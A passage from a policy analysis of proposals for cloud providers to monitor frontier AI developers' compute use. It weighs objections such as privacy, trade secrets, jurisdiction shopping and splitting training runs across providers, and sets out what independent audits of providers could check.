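Governments may want to give the providers this role because they already trust them. FedRAMP has certified their clouds, and British financial authorities supervise them as critical third parties. Heim and colleagues cite FedRAMP's requirements as an example of what security standards for frontier AI could look like. Those requirements suit the securing role, because FedRAMP's assessors examine how a provider protects data. But the assessors have never tested whether a provider would report a developer it partly owns,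 so a government that took the certificate as proof of this would be relying on trust inheritance.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most obvious objection. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks would use information providers already hold about a small number of large companies, and that European data protection law mainly protects individuals. Providers could keep the details to themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

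The reply is more convincing about personal privacy than about trade secrets. Patterns of chip use can reveal when a developer is training its next model and roughly how large it is, which is valuable to a provider with a rival model. Foreign customers also have reason to worry about what the American government could demand. According to the paper, in 2022 the government used its foreign intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

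Customers could also move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues accept that one country acting alone might push risky projects out of sight, and they call for an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that joined could make access to advanced chips conditional on similar oversight. This condition would work only while the United States and its partners led in making the chips, and they concede that it could hurt the American chip industry. Some governments might also prefer to stay out and attract the business.

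A developer might instead divide its work among many accounts. If they are all with one cloud provider, it can add up their use as long as it knows who is behind them. If they are with several, the providers would have to share information without revealing their customers' secrets or breaking competition law. Heim and colleagues argue that evasion would be impractical anyway, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to stay under it at each, and few providers could supply even one of those shares.

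The argument depends heavily on that factor of ten. A developer whose model needed only twice the threshold could stay under it by splitting the work among three providers. More efficient training methods would also let a developer build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep revising the threshold, and providers to measure how fast a customer uses computing power as well as how much it uses in total.

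The most serious objection for users of hosted models is that much of the harm comes from running a model, which can take very little computing power. Heim and colleagues answer that a provider can probably detect large deployments, and that the computing power used reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast. They suggest that rules for deployment could also consider whether a model has internet access or acts with little supervision. But a benefits agency's AI agent could mistakenly stop a thousand payments while using too little computing power for anyone to notice. Heim and colleagues accept that their approach suits the risks of large-scale AI and that governments will need other measures too.

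### What an independent audit would add

An outside auditor could check the provider as well as its customers. It could compare the number of chips the provider had bought with the hours it had billed to customers or assigned to its own AI teams, and use electricity records to look for work that was neither billed nor assigned. It could run jobs of a known type to find out how often the provider's software misjudged them. It could also compare the provider's treatment of a developer it had invested in with its treatment of others in similar cases. For some of the same reasons, Heim and colleagues propose spot checks on providers and a registry to which companies would have to report sales and transfers of the most advanced AI chips.

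The audits under the accord will not do this, because they are meant to assess each company's controls over its own models. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the four points provide for reports to the board but not to a regulator. Microsoft's second review had similar limits. It used an outside firm, Covington & Burling, but Microsoft hired the firm itself, and only after the story was public.

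A regulator could rely on a provider's figures only if the auditor could examine the provider's internal use of chips as well as its customers' accounts. The auditor would also have to be required to send its findings to the government, and the company it was auditing must not be able to dismiss it. Even then, the auditor could not normally read customers' work. It could find that a provider had hidden a training run, but would need the developer's cooperation to learn what the model could do.
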